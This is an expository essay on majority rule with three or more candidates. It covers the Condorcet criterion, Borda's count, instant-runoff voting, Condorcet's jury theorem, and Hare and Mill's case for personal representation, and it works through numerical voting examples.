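# Majority rule, the Condorcet criterion and the debate over ranking candidates or selecting a winner

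## Majority rule with two candidates and with more

Majority rule is the principle that, when a group chooses between two options, the option more voters prefer wins. Few people object to it when there are two candidates. With three or more, people who accept majority rule have disagreed since the eighteenth century about what it requires.

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, proposed comparing the candidates two at a time and electing the one who would beat each of the others. This requirement is now called the Condorcet criterion. Many theorists regard it as the natural extension of majority rule, particularly in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions. A rival tradition goes back to the English lawyer Thomas Hare and the philosopher John Stuart Mill. Its adherents also ask whether enough voters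 ranked the winner at or near the top to provide a mandate, meaning an authority to hold the office that goes beyond being preferable to somebody else. In practice, the two sides disagree mostly about instant-runoff voting, which Australians use to elect their House of Representatives but which does not always elect the candidate who would beat each of the others.

### Why two candidates are easy

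In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that simple majority rule is the only voting rule for two options that meets a certain set of conditions, which Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, divides into four. Anonymity means that the result depends only on how many voters took each side. Neutrality means that the rule favours neither option, so that if all the voters changed sides, the result would change too. The third condition is that any one voter who changes a vote breaks a tie, and the fourth is that a vote for an option never hurts it.

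Suppose option X has more votes than option Y, and just enough of X's supporters abstain to make the two sides equal. Under anonymity and neutrality, there is then no basis for choosing either option, so the result is a tie. If the abstainers return one at a time, the first breaks the tie in favour of X, and X remains the winner as the others return.

Any other rule for two options therefore violates one of the conditions, sometimes for good reason. Companies violate anonymity when they weight votes by shareholding. A two-thirds requirement for changing the status quo violates neutrality. So does requiring more jury votes to convict than to acquit, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* notes that a presumption of innocence may justify this bias.

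With two candidates, majority rule also ensures that no voter can gain by voting for the candidate he or she likes less. When three or more candidates could win, a voter can sometimes gain by voting insincerely under any rule that leaves nothing to chance, unless the rule lets a single voter decide the outcome.

### What changes with three

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* points out that "the candidate whom more than half the voters support" has several readings when there are more than two candidates. It could mean that more than half the voters put the candidate first, that more than half prefer the candidate to some particular rival, or that more than half prefer the candidate to each rival in turn. It could also mean that the candidate gains majority support only after weaker contenders have dropped out. With two candidates, these readings are equivalent.

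An election with 100 voters and three candidates, A, B and C, shows how far they can come apart. Each voter ranks all three:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | C | B |
| 35 | B | C | A |
| 13 | C | A | B |
| 12 | C | B | A |

It may help to picture A on the left, B on the right and C somewhere between them, although the arithmetic does not depend on this. The full set of ballots is called the profile. The candidate at the top of a ballot is that voter's first preference, so A has 40 first preferences, B has 35 and C has 25. We assume for now that everyone votes sincerely.

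Nobody has more than half the first preferences. But the rankings hold more information than that, because they show how each voter would choose between any two of the candidates. To find the pairwise majority between A and C, ignore B and count each ballot for whichever of A and C stands higher on it. The 40 voters in the top row prefer A. Everyone else prefers C, who wins by 60 to 40. The same exercise for every pair gives these totals:

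| Votes for | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 53 | 40 |
| B | 47 | – | 35 |
| C | 60 | 65 | – |

C beats both rivals and is therefore the Condorcet winner, a candidate who wins a majority against each of the others in pairwise contests. B loses to both and is the Condorcet loser. The Condorcet criterion requires an election rule to choose the Condorcet winner whenever one exists, so here it must choose C.

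Some profiles have no Condorcet winner. For example, three voters might rank three candidates in the orders X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y. Two voters then prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Condorcet discovered these majority cycles. Whichever candidate wins, two of the three voters prefer the same other candidate.

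Three voters can rank three candidates in 216 different combinations, and Miller counts 12 that produce a cycle, a little under 6 percent. If voters in a very large electorate ranked three candidates at random, the chance of a cycle would approach 8.8 percent, and it rises steeply as candidates are added. Miller treats random rankings as close to a worst case, since real opinions have some structure, and even a slight tendency for voters to line up from left to right makes cycles much rarer.

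### More than half the first preferences

A candidate with a majority of first preferences is always a Condorcet winner. More than half the voters rank that candidate above every rival, so the candidate wins every pairwise contest.

The reverse does not hold. C is the Condorcet winner of the 100-voter election with only 25 first preferences, the fewest of the three. With four candidates, a Condorcet winner may have no first preferences, and Miller gives an example with three voters. It adds a fourth candidate, W, to the cycle among X, Y and Z, in second place on every ballot. Each of the other three is first on one ballot and below W on the other two, so W beats each of them 2 to 1.

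Miller points out that a candidate with more than half the first preferences defeats every rival with the same majority, while a Condorcet winner may need a different majority for each contest. C's 60 votes against A come from C's own 25 supporters and the 35 who like B best. C's 65 votes against B come from the same 25 and the 40 who like A best. Only the 25 belong to both majorities. One can regard this as evidence that C has broad appeal or as a sign that no single majority supports C, and much of the later argument depends on which description a writer finds more convincing.

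### Plurality

Under plurality voting, also called first-past-the-post, each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. Britain elects its House of Commons this way, and most American elections use it too. In the 100-voter election, A wins with 40 votes. The ballots don't show that 60 voters prefer C to A.

A is at least not the Condorcet loser, but plurality can elect one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Social Choice Theory* entry, 34 percent of voters rank the candidates X, Y, Z, 33 percent rank them Y, Z, X, and 33 percent rank them Z, Y, X. Plurality elects X, whom 66 percent of voters rank last.

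### Instant-runoff voting

In instant-runoff voting, voters rank the candidates and officials count the ballots in rounds. Officials first sort the ballots by first preference. If one candidate has more than half, that candidate wins. Otherwise, they eliminate the candidate with the fewest votes and transfer each of that candidate's ballots to the voter's next choice still in the race. They repeat this until a candidate has a majority.

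In the 100-voter election, a majority is 51 votes. The first count gives A 40, B 35 and C 25, so the rule eliminates C, the Condorcet winner. Of C's 25 ballots, 13 rank A next and 12 rank B next, so A wins the second count 53 to 47.

Officials looked at the second preferences of C's 25 supporters but not those of the other 75 voters, all of whom had put C second, because A and B were both still in the race when the count ended. The result also depended on the order of elimination. If six of B's supporters had put C first, the first count would have been A 40, C 31, B 29. B would have been eliminated, all 29 remaining B ballots would have passed to C, and C would have beaten A by 60 to 40.

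With more candidates, the procedure takes more rounds of counting. The Australian Parliamentary Education Office's *Preferential voting example* also uses 100 votes. Maria starts with 39, Ari with 35, Joe with 20 and Lauren with 6. Lauren is eliminated first, and the totals become Maria 40, Ari 39 and Joe 21. Joe is eliminated next, and 15 of his votes pass to Ari and 6 to Maria. Ari, who trailed Maria in both earlier counts, wins by 54 to 46.

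Morton (2025) observes in *The Australian Vote* that the method can never elect a Condorcet loser, because the winner has to defeat at least one opponent in the final two-way count. According to *Preferential Voting Systems*, a guide from ECANZ, the council of Australian and New Zealand electoral authorities, a winner needs more than half of all valid votes. The last count guarantees this if voters must rank every candidate. If they may rank fewer, a ballot drops out of the count (it "exhausts") once all the candidates marked on it have been eliminated, and the winner may then hold a majority only of the ballots that remain.

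This method has many names. Australians call it preferential voting. In Britain, and in much of the academic literature, it is called the alternative vote. Americans call it instant-runoff voting or, increasingly, ranked-choice voting, although the second label is loose because other rules also use ranked ballots. Theorists often call it the Hare rule or Hare method, although Hare invented the single transferable vote, a system for filling several seats at once. Instant-runoff voting is the one-seat case of that system. The method also has an older name, "Ware's method", after the American William Robert Ware.

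The two-round system that France uses for its presidential elections is a different rule. It keeps the top two candidates and drops everyone else together. With three candidates and unchanged preferences it must agree with instant-runoff voting, but with four it may not. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Voting Methods* entry gives an example with 19 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 7 | A, B, C, D |
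| 5 | B, C, D, A |
| 4 | D, B, C, A |
| 3 | C, D, A, B |

A and B lead on first preferences, and A wins the runoff between them by 10 to 9. Under instant-runoff voting, C is eliminated first and its three ballots transfer to D, which puts D ahead of B. B is then eliminated, and D beats A by 12 to 7.

### The Borda count

Jean-Charles de Borda, a French engineer and mathematician of Condorcet's generation, proposed that voters rank the candidates and that each position on the ballot earn points. With three candidates, a first place is worth two points, a second place one and a third place nothing. The candidate with the most points wins.

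In the 100-voter election, A earns 80 points from 40 first places and 13 from second places, for a total of 93. B earns 70 points from first places and 12 from second places, for a total of 82. C earns 50 points from first places and 75 from second places, and wins with 125.

A candidate's Borda total equals the candidate's votes in all the pairwise contests added together, because each ballot gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below. C, for example, has 60 votes against A and 65 against B, for a total of 125. Condorcet's method counts the contests a candidate wins, whereas Borda's in effect adds up the votes, so under Borda's a heavy win in one contest can make up for a narrow loss in another.

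This profile therefore does not show that the Borda count reliably elects the Condorcet winner. The Borda count can even reject a candidate whom a majority puts first. In Miller's example, 54 voters rank the parties Conservative, Labour, Liberal, and 46 rank them Labour, Liberal, Conservative. The Conservative has 54 first preferences and 108 points, but Labour, whom nobody ranks last, wins with 146.

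### Ranking the candidates or filling the office

Plurality and instant-runoff voting elect A, while the Borda count and the pairwise comparisons favour C. The arithmetic is correct in every case, so an argument for either candidate has to depend on some idea of what the election is for.

The purpose of an election might be to find a social ranking, a single order of all the candidates derived from the voters' separate rankings. In the 100-voter election, majorities prefer C to A, A to B, and C to B, which gives the order C, A, B. Morton, who defends instant-runoff voting, concedes that if the aim is a social ranking, it is very hard to see how a Condorcet winner could belong anywhere except at the top. A majority cycle is a serious problem for this approach because the majorities then don't form an order.

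An election might instead be meant to find who has enough support, of the right kind, to hold the office. That requires only winner selection, which means choosing one candidate without claiming to rank the others. It leaves open what the right kind of support is. One could argue that it is a majority over each rival, in which case C should still win. On Morton's reading, Hare and Mill thought that a candidate's standing against rivals should count, but so should a high place on enough ballots. A had 40 first preferences and 53 votes in the final count. Sixty voters preferred C to A, though 35 of them ranked B first.

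## Condorcet's case for the candidate who beats every other, 1785–1788

Condorcet thought that an election, like a trial, has a right answer. One candidate would serve the public best, the voters try to judge who that is, and the best election rule is the one most likely to pick that candidate. He set out this view in 1785 in the *Essai*, a long book on the probability that a vote produces the correct decision. It led him to compare candidates in pairs and to disagree with Borda, his colleague at the Academy of Sciences in Paris.

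### Borda's memoir

On 14 July 1784 Condorcet told the Academy that he intended to publish the *Essai*. A week later Borda read a memoir on elections and claimed priority, saying he had presented the same ideas in 1770. According to Brian (2008), in *Condorcet and Borda in 1784*, no historian has found a trace of that earlier presentation. Condorcet, who edited the Academy's publications as its permanent secretary, quickly put Borda's memoir into the volume then in press. That volume covered 1781, so the memoir is often dated three years too early. Brian also finds no evidence that the two men ever discussed the mathematics. Their documented dispute consists of Borda's memoir and Condorcet's printed comments.

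Borda, in *On elections by ballot*, attacked the common belief that the candidate with the most votes must be the one the voters prefer. He imagined 21 voters:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 7 | A | C | B |
| 7 | B | C | A |
| 6 | C | B | A |

Candidate A wins under plurality with eight of the 21 votes, but the other 13 voters prefer both B and C to A. Borda compared B and C to two athletes who wear each other out and then lose to a third, weaker one.

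Borda's remedy was to have voters rank the candidates and to award points by position. He made the steps between positions equal because, if a voter puts B between A and C, nothing on the ballot shows that B is closer to one than to the other. He also argued that a given position should be worth the same on every ballot because the voters are equals. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, C gets 47, B 42 and A 37. Borda proved that points give the same result as adding up each candidate's votes in separate contests between every pair, but he preferred the ranked ballot because separate contests would become unmanageable with many candidates.

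C is also the Condorcet winner here, by 13 to 8 against each rival, so Condorcet had no reason to object to this example. A calculation at the end of the memoir shows how much the two men disagreed. Borda asked how many first preferences a candidate would need to be certain of winning on points. In the worst case, all the other voters rank the candidate last and the same rival first, and the candidate's own supporters all rank that rival second. With *m* candidates, the candidate then needs more than (*m* − 1)/*m* of the first preferences, which is two-thirds with three candidates and three-quarters with four. When there are as many candidates as voters, the candidate needs every first preference, and Borda remarked that this might justify the practice of a northern nation that elected its king unanimously. A candidate with a majority of first preferences could therefore lose under Borda's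 method, but he did not treat this as an objection to it.

### Voters as judges

Voting takes up a small part of the *Essai*, which also deals at length with trial juries and legislatures. Barnett (2021) explains in *The French Connection* that Condorcet's question throughout was how a society could be confident that its collective decisions were correct. A jury decides correctly when it convicts the guilty and acquits the innocent, and Condorcet took voters to decide correctly when they choose the candidate who would best serve the common good. Voters can be mistaken about who that is, but if we assign each voter a probability of being right, we can calculate the probability that the group is right.

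The comparison with a jury was less strange in eighteenth-century France than it may sound now. The historian Patrice Gueniffey observes that in the elections of the Revolution, which had no declared candidates, people saw voting as judging men rather than choosing policy.

In a passage reproduced in the lecture slides *Condorcet, la démocratie et les lumières*, Condorcet wrote that societies first adopted majority rule to keep the peace. Authority had to belong to those who had force, so the smaller number gave way to the larger. But he argued that in his own time, those who controlled public force had an interest in using it only to uphold decisions that agreed with the truth.

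The result that connects majorities with truth now goes by the name of Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose that *n* voters, an odd number, face a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same probability *p* of choosing correctly, and the voters' errors are independent, so that knowing one voter is wrong tells us nothing about the others. The probability that the majority is right is then

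P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. If *p* is above one half, the majority of a group of three or more is more reliable than a single voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows.

If three voters are each independently right 60 percent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8 percent of the time. With 101 such voters, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. But if each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority of 101 voters is right about 2 percent of the time, and adding voters makes it right even less often.

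These figures apply before the votes are counted. After the count, the probability that the majority is right depends on its margin. If neither answer was more likely to begin with, a majority that is ahead by *d* votes is right with probability 1/(1 + (*q*/*p*)^*d*), where *q* is 1 − *p*. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the example of 14 voters who are each right 70 percent of the time and who split 8 to 6, in which case the majority is right with probability 0.845. A split of 1,001 to 999 among equally reliable voters would give the same probability, because opposing votes cancel out and leave a surplus of two in both cases.

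### From pairs to a ranking

Condorcet's jury theorem covers questions with two possible answers, but an election with three candidates has at least three. Condorcet therefore broke each voter's ranking into propositions of the form "A is better than B". Three candidates give three such propositions, and *n* candidates give *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Each proposition is either true or false, so the majority's vote on it is evidence of which it is.

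He complained that under plurality someone who votes for A says nothing about whether B is better than C. His illustration, in Barnett's translation, has 60 voters:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | A | C | B |
| 19 | B | C | A |
| 16 | C | B | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

By first preferences, the candidates rank A, B, C, with 23, 19 and 18 votes. But the voters judge C better than B by 41 to 19, C better than A by 37 to 23, and B better than A by 35 to 25. These majority judgments rank the candidates C, B, A, the reverse of their order by first preferences.

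Even voters who are right about each pair just 51 percent of the time would provide some evidence here. Taking each comparison by itself, the margin formula makes it about 71 percent likely that C is better than B, 64 percent likely that C is better than A, and 60 percent likely that B is better than A. Each majority proposition is more likely than its opposite and the three are consistent, so C, B, A is the most likely complete ranking. Condorcet thus gets from majority rule to a social ranking, which is an estimate of how good the candidates are, and the winner is the candidate ranked first.

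A candidate with more than half the first preferences is always at the top of such a ranking. Condorcet was willing to let an assembly keep ordinary voting if it did not have to choose on the spot and treated nobody as elected without more than half the votes.

### When the majorities conflict

The propositions don't always fit together. Condorcet changed the lower preferences of his 60 voters but kept 23 first preferences for A, 19 for B and 18 for C. Now 23 voters rank the candidates A, B, C; 17 rank them B, C, A; two rank them B, A, C; ten rank them C, A, B; and eight rank them C, B, A. The voters prefer B to C by 42 to 18, C to A by 35 to 25, and A to B by 33 to 27. Three such propositions can combine in eight ways, of which six correspond to rankings and two, including this one, are cycles.

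On Condorcet's premise, the candidates' true merits cannot form a cycle, so when the majorities do, at least one of them must be mistaken. He inferred that a cycle is a sign of uncertainty among the voters. For three candidates, his rule was to drop the proposition with the smallest majority and keep the other two. Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024), in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, quote the passage in which he adopts the two propositions that are "most probable". In the example, the proposition with the smallest majority is that A is better than B, with 33 votes. Dropping it gives the ranking B, C, A, so B wins.

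For three candidates the rule is clear, and Brandt and colleagues point out that many modern methods agree with it. They describe Condorcet's treatment of four or more as vague and ultimately elusive. One of his own examples shows the difficulty. Among four candidates, A beats B, C and D, while B beats C, C beats D, and D beats B. A is plainly the winner, since the contradiction involves only B, C and D. Suppose, however, that A's victory over B has the smallest majority of the six. Striking out the weakest proposition, that A beats B, would leave the cycle intact and discard part of the evidence for A. A more careful version would strike out only propositions that belong to a cycle. But with more candidates a single proposition can belong to several cycles, and the winner may then depend on whether the cycles are broken one at a time or all at once. Two centuries later, *Condorcet's Theory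 of Voting* (Young 1988) offered a statistical reconstruction of what Condorcet had been aiming at.

### The 81 voters

Condorcet dealt with Borda's method in a passage that, on Brian's account, he added to the *Essai* before sending it to the printer. He did not name Borda, referring only to a celebrated geometer. He granted that the method was very simple and that, with a suitable choice of points, it would avoid many of the errors of plurality. But it could still contradict the majority, and he produced an election with 81 voters to prove it. Barnett gives the profile as follows:

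| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A | B | C |
| 1 | A | C | B |
| 29 | B | A | C |
| 10 | B | C | A |
| 10 | C | A | B |
| 1 | C | B | A |

A is preferred to B on 30 + 1 + 10 = 41 ballots, and B to A on the other 40. A also beats C, by 60 to 21, and so is the Condorcet winner. To see what a points system would do, one only has to count how often each candidate appears in each position:

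| Candidate | First places | Second places | Third places |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31 | 39 | 11 |
| B | 39 | 31 | 11 |
| C | 11 | 11 | 59 |

With Borda's three, two and one points, B wins with 190 to A's 182. A and B have the same number of third places, but B has eight more first places and A has eight more second places. If a first place is worth *s* points and a second place *t*, B finishes ahead of A by 8(*s* − *t*). B therefore beats A under every points system that gives more for a first place than for a second, including plurality, which gives one point for a first place and none for anything else.

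B's advantage comes from where voters place C. Ten voters rank the candidates B, C, A, putting B two places ahead of A, while only one ranks them A, C, B. In Condorcet's view, a voter's opinion of C has no bearing on whether A is better than B, and a majority of the voters prefer A to B.

Borda had an answer available. If equal steps are the fairest reading of a ballot, then a voter who places another candidate between B and A has declared a bigger difference between them than one who places them side by side, and the count ought to reflect it. Condorcet's own theory offers B some help as well. When a majority is ahead by a single vote, the margin formula reduces to *p*, so the verdict of all 81 voters that A is better than B is exactly as reliable as the opinion of one of them. Meanwhile B beats C by 69 to 12, a bigger win than A's. Young notes that Condorcet's claim about the likeliest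 best candidate is not strictly true and that Borda's rule sometimes gives the sharper estimate. (Critics have since attacked the example from another direction, by removing sets of ballots that appear to cancel out.)

Condorcet never put the argument against Borda in terms of probability. Brian describes the passage in the *Essai* as purely numerical. When Condorcet returned to Borda's method in 1788, in an appendix to a book on provincial assemblies, he again left probability out because he was writing for citizens who would take part in the assemblies and wanted a simple arithmetical argument. The example of the 81 voters therefore shows that points can overturn a majority. It does not establish whether they should ever be allowed to, and a reader who agrees with Borda about what a ballot means need not be persuaded by it.

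### Elimination and other practical methods

Condorcet also knew of what is now called instant-runoff voting. Edward Nanson, a Melbourne mathematician who later took up Condorcet's cause, reported in *Wake's Method* (a misprint for "Ware's Method") that Condorcet had mentioned it only to condemn it. He cited a page in the 1804 edition of Condorcet's works. Nanson himself objected that the method may reject the Condorcet winner, as it did in the 100-voter election.

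The same thing happens in Condorcet's first election with 60 voters. C has the fewest first preferences, 18, and is eliminated first. Sixteen of those ballots pass to B and two to A, so B wins by 35 to 25, although the voters prefer C to B by 41 to 19.

The Academy's volume contains a related complaint, in the summary of Borda's memoir that Brian attributes to Condorcet. Some bodies voted repeatedly until one candidate had more than half the votes, or more than two-thirds. According to the summary, this works only because some voters abandon the person they think best for the best of those who can still win. The office then goes to somebody whom most voters consider "not unworthy", and the procedure is better at avoiding a bad choice than at finding the best one. Condorcet wanted elections to identify merit, but someone who thinks they should find a candidate whom enough people will accept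 might count this in the procedure's favour.

Condorcet's practical proposals were less demanding than his theory. Comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons with ten candidates and 190 with twenty. In 1793, when he chaired the committee drafting a constitution for the new French republic, he proposed a simpler method. Nanson describes it in *Condorcet's Practical Method*, and Geneva seems to have used it for a time. With three candidates, anyone with more than half the first preferences wins. If no one has more than half, officials add each candidate's first and second preferences together and elect the candidate with the highest total.

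Nanson gave an example with 16 voters in which Condorcet's working method elects the candidate his theory places last. Five voters rank the candidates A, B, C; five rank them C, B, A; two A, C, B; two B, A, C; and two C, A, B. On first preferences A and C have seven votes each and B has two. Adding second places gives B 12, A 11 and C 9, so B wins. But B loses to both A and C by 9 to 7, which makes B the Condorcet loser.

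The Academy adopted Borda's count for its membership elections in 1795, according to an article from the Mathematical Association of America (MAA).

### If voters are wrong together, or want different things

Condorcet worried most about whether voters were competent. He thought that a very large assembly could not consist of very enlightened people, and a large group is almost sure to be wrong if *p*, the probability that each voter is right, falls below one half. He concluded in the *Essai* that the progress of reason would do more for people's welfare than the form of their constitutions.

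*Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) notes that when voters differ in ability but err independently, the majority is still typically more accurate than the average voter. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) calls independence perhaps the most difficult of the jury theorem's assumptions to relax, and arguably the most consequential in practice.

An opinion leader can make a majority much less reliable. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) describes an early model by Boland, Proschan and Tong, which assumed a leader no more competent than anybody else. Suppose that everyone, including the leader, is right 60 percent of the time, and that each of 101 voters has an even chance of copying the leader instead of thinking independently. Each of the others is then right with probability 0.8 when the leader is right and 0.3 when the leader is wrong, so the majority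 almost certainly agrees with the leader. The group is right about 60 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent if everyone voted independently. In a very large electorate, the majority almost always follows the leader once each voter's chance of copying exceeds one in six.

Later researchers have shown that the theorem still holds under some dependence between voters, for instance when their average correlation is low enough, and that negative correlation can even strengthen it. But voters who read the same newspapers or belong to the same party tend to make the same mistakes. A majority of 60 to 40 may then be much weaker evidence than the margin formula implies. Condorcet's rule for cycles also becomes less reliable, because the largest majority may only be the one whose voters copied each other most.

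Condorcet also assumed that voters are equally likely to be right about every pair of candidates. A more natural assumption is that they can more easily tell an excellent candidate from a poor one than from a good one, and *Maximum Likelihood Approach to Vote Aggregation with Variable Probabilities* revises the theory accordingly. On this assumption, a voter who ranks two candidates far apart may be more likely to be right about that pair than a voter who ranks them next to each other. Borda's points imply something similar.

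All this assumes that voters are trying to answer the same question. Suppose instead that each of the 81 voters chooses whichever of A and B would lower their own taxes. Then 41 voters may be right to choose A, and 40 may be right to choose B. Nobody has made a mistake, so there are no errors for a large group to average out, and it is no longer clear what *p* would measure.

Part of the case for electing A still holds, because a majority would prefer A if B took office. Brandt and colleagues use this to motivate the Condorcet criterion, since a coordinated majority could overthrow any other winner. The argument needs no assumption about truth, and it gives the 40 voters who preferred B no reason to think they were wrong. It suits choosing a winner better than ranking all the candidates, because nobody needs to overthrow the second-placed candidate in favour of the third. In a cycle, it can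 still support electing the candidate whose replacement would have the fewest supporters, but as a way to limit discontent and no longer because that choice is most likely to be correct.

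## Hare and Mill: a vote as the choice of a representative, 1857–1867

Thomas Hare, an English barrister, was concerned about the voters on the losing side, who had no member of their own choosing until the next election. Condorcet had feared instead that a bad method of counting would miss the best candidate. Picking each district's winner more carefully would not have helped the losing voters much. In the 100-voter election, the Condorcet criterion requires C to win, and 75 of the voters would then have a member who was not their first choice.

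Hare proposed a remedy in 1857 in a pamphlet, *The Machinery of Representation*, and at much greater length in 1859 in *A Treatise on the Election of Representatives*. The pamphlet attracted little attention, but the *Treatise* attracted more, largely because John Stuart Mill championed it. In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill placed the plan "among the very greatest improvements yet made" in government, and in 1867 he proposed it to the House of Commons.

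### Voters without a member

The traditional answer to Hare's complaint was that losing voters had "virtual" representation. In a University of Padua thesis on Hare's proposals, Stefano Marostica explains that defenders of this view, such as Edmund Burke, thought each member represented the whole nation. Hare replied that a member could represent only the people who had voted for him. He wanted "personal representation", in which each voter would have an individual tie to a member they had helped elect.

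In the last edition of the *Treatise*, Hare used the general election of 1868 to illustrate the problem. Ten winners had a combined 159,650 votes and another ten had only 1,873, while ten losing candidates had 83,217.

Hare thought the existing system also served many winning voters badly. To win a district they had to unite behind a party and its candidate, so they asked who could succeed instead of who ought to. Mill made the same point in his 1867 speech, published as *Speech of J. S. Mill, Esq., M.P., on Personal Representation*. He wondered how many electors were represented by the member they would have picked with a free choice, and suspected that in many constituencies none were.

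Hare's motives were not especially democratic. According to Marostica, he feared that a wider franchise would let the working class outvote everyone else, and he hoped that educated voters scattered around the country would combine to elect able men. Mill shared that hope. But the complaint that losing voters go unrepresented is equally valid whichever group loses, and Mill pointed out that workers, who were a minority in most constituencies under the franchise of the time, would have gained most from the plan.

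Hare also accepted that when people disagree, the majority must decide. He compared majority rule to "an engine of enormous power which crushes all opposing forces". In this comparison, an election builds the engine. The majority has to be able to use the engine once it exists, but Hare saw no reason why the same majority should control every step of its construction. Condorcet had treated juries, assemblies and electorates alike as bodies that reach decisions, whereas Hare thought that voters electing a legislature only choose the people who will decide.

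### Hare's plan

Officials would first add up all the votes cast in the country and divide the total by the number of seats in the House of Commons, ignoring any fraction. Hare called the result the quota. If 1,974,000 people voted and there were 658 seats, the quota would be 3,000.

Any candidate with a quota of votes would win a seat, wherever the voters lived. Three thousand people spread over a hundred towns could elect a member just as three thousand neighbours could. Hare wanted voters who disliked the choice in their own district to be free to form "another society and another partnership", and these groups became known as voluntary constituencies.

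Votes could still be wasted on a famous candidate who attracted far more than a quota or an obscure one who fell short. Hare therefore let voters list further names in order of preference. Once a candidate had a quota, officials would pass each surplus ballot to the next name on it that could still use the vote. They would do the same with ballots for a candidate who had no chance of reaching the quota. Hare's original system chose the surplus ballots at random, as Morton notes. Mill preferred that a candidate first keep the ballots of voters who would otherwise have no representative, and that officials draw lots for the rest.

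A small example with 30 voters, three seats and four candidates shows how this works:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | P | Q | S | R |
| 6 | Q | P | R | S |
| 7 | R | S | Q | P |
| 3 | S | R | Q | P |

The quota is 30 divided by 3, or 10. P has 14 first preferences and wins a seat. Ten of those ballots stay with P, and the other four pass to Q, who had six and now wins a seat with ten. That leaves one seat, with seven votes for R and three for S. Officials eliminate S and pass the three ballots to R, who reaches ten. Each member now has ten ballots, and no ballot has counted for more than one member.

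### The Danish version

Carl Andræ, a mathematician who was Denmark's minister of finance, had devised a very similar system by 1855. Danish voters first used it in 1856. *Proportional Representation* (Hoag and Hallett, 1926) reprints its rules. The chairman mixed the ballots in an urn, drew them one at a time and read out the top name on each. Once a name had come up often enough to fill the quota, that candidate had a seat and the chairman set those ballots aside. From then on he struck the name off any ballot where it appeared first and read the next one.

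Andræ's rules did not transfer ballots from losing candidates. Any remaining seats went to the candidates with the most votes, provided they had more than half a quota. In the 30-voter example, R would take the last seat with seven votes, and the three supporters of S would have no representative.

Andræ and Hare seem to have worked independently, but neither was the first. Hoag and Hallett give the credit to Thomas Wright Hill, an English schoolmaster who designed the rules for electing the committee of a Birmingham literary and scientific society in 1821. Any five members who agreed on a name could put that person on the committee. If someone received more than five votes, the surplus papers, drawn by lot, went back to the voters, who could then name somebody else. Hill's son Rowland wrote in his diary that every committee member "is returned by unanimous votes".

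### What a second preference means

In the 30-voter example, R wins a seat and S does not, although a majority of voters prefer S to R. That majority is 17 to 13, made up of the 14 voters in the top row and the three who put S first.

This is not a mistake on Hare's theory, though it looks like one if rankings are evidence about which candidates are better, as Condorcet thought. The 14 voters in the top row already have P or Q as their member. If they could also choose between R and S, they would help pick a member for the other voters as well as for themselves.

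Mill wrote that a ballot "would only be counted for one candidate". Elsewhere he called the lower names on it "secondary or contingent votes". A second preference is thus an instruction about what to do with the ballot if the first-choice candidate cannot use it. Condorcet would have counted the same mark, along with everyone else's, as a judgment that one candidate is better than another, and Borda would have turned it into points. The 14 voters in the top row prefer S to R, but Hare's officials have no use for that information.

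A voter's ranking sets the order in which candidates can claim the ballot, but a vote counted for a lower preference is worth as much as one counted for a first. When Parliament gave the West Riding of Yorkshire four members, Mill regretted that it had divided the county instead of letting a candidate win with a quarter of the votes, whether first or secondary.

Hare did not always keep to this principle. Marostica reports that in a revised version of the 1857 pamphlet, Hare had officials use every position on the ballots to decide whom to eliminate. They would count a candidate's first places in full, divide the second places by two, the third places by three, and so on, and add the results. The candidate with the lowest total would drop out, and each ballot on which that candidate stood first would pass to the next name.

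This could make a big difference. In the 100-voter election, A has 40 first places, 13 second and 47 third, for a total of about 62.2. B has 35, 12 and 53, for about 58.7. C has 25 first places and 75 second, for 62.5. Hare's calculation would therefore eliminate B rather than C. B's 35 ballots would pass to C, who would beat A by 60 to 40. Hare designed the calculation for filling the House of Commons, so this is not how he said anyone should fill one seat. But it is curious that his early arithmetic rescues the Condorcet winner in an election where the method now named after him does not. (It would not always do so, since it adds up positions instead of comparing pairs.)

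Hoag and Hallett say that Hare did not begin eliminating the lowest candidates until 1865, which seems to conflict with the clause from 1857. They may mean elimination based only on current votes, which is the form that lasted.

### The majority of a majority

Mill's case for the plan rests on a distinction between making decisions and choosing representatives. "In a representative body actually deliberating, the minority must of course be overruled," he wrote, but he argued that the minority should still have representatives in that body. If a third of the voters hold an opinion, a third of the members should hold it too, even though the other two-thirds can outvote them.

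He argued that excluding local minorities could even defeat the majority. Suppose that districts of equal size each divide 51 to 49 and that the House then passes a bill by the same margin. The members who voted for the bill have the support of 51 percent of 51 percent of the voters, or about 26 percent. The other voters, who either lost in their districts or elected members who voted against the bill, may well oppose it.

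In his 1867 speech Mill used a less extreme case, in which two-fifths of the electors have no representative and the members elected by the other three-fifths decide a question by two to one. The winning side represents two-thirds of three-fifths, which is two-fifths of the nation. Mill called this the majority of a majority. Under Hare's plan each member has the same number of supporters, so more than half the members would represent more than half the voters.

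This assumes, as Mill acknowledged, that members express the opinions of the people who elected them. A voter who picks a member for his views on the Church may disagree with him about taxes. Under Hare's plan, a majority of members may therefore differ from a majority of voters even when every ballot has helped elect somebody.

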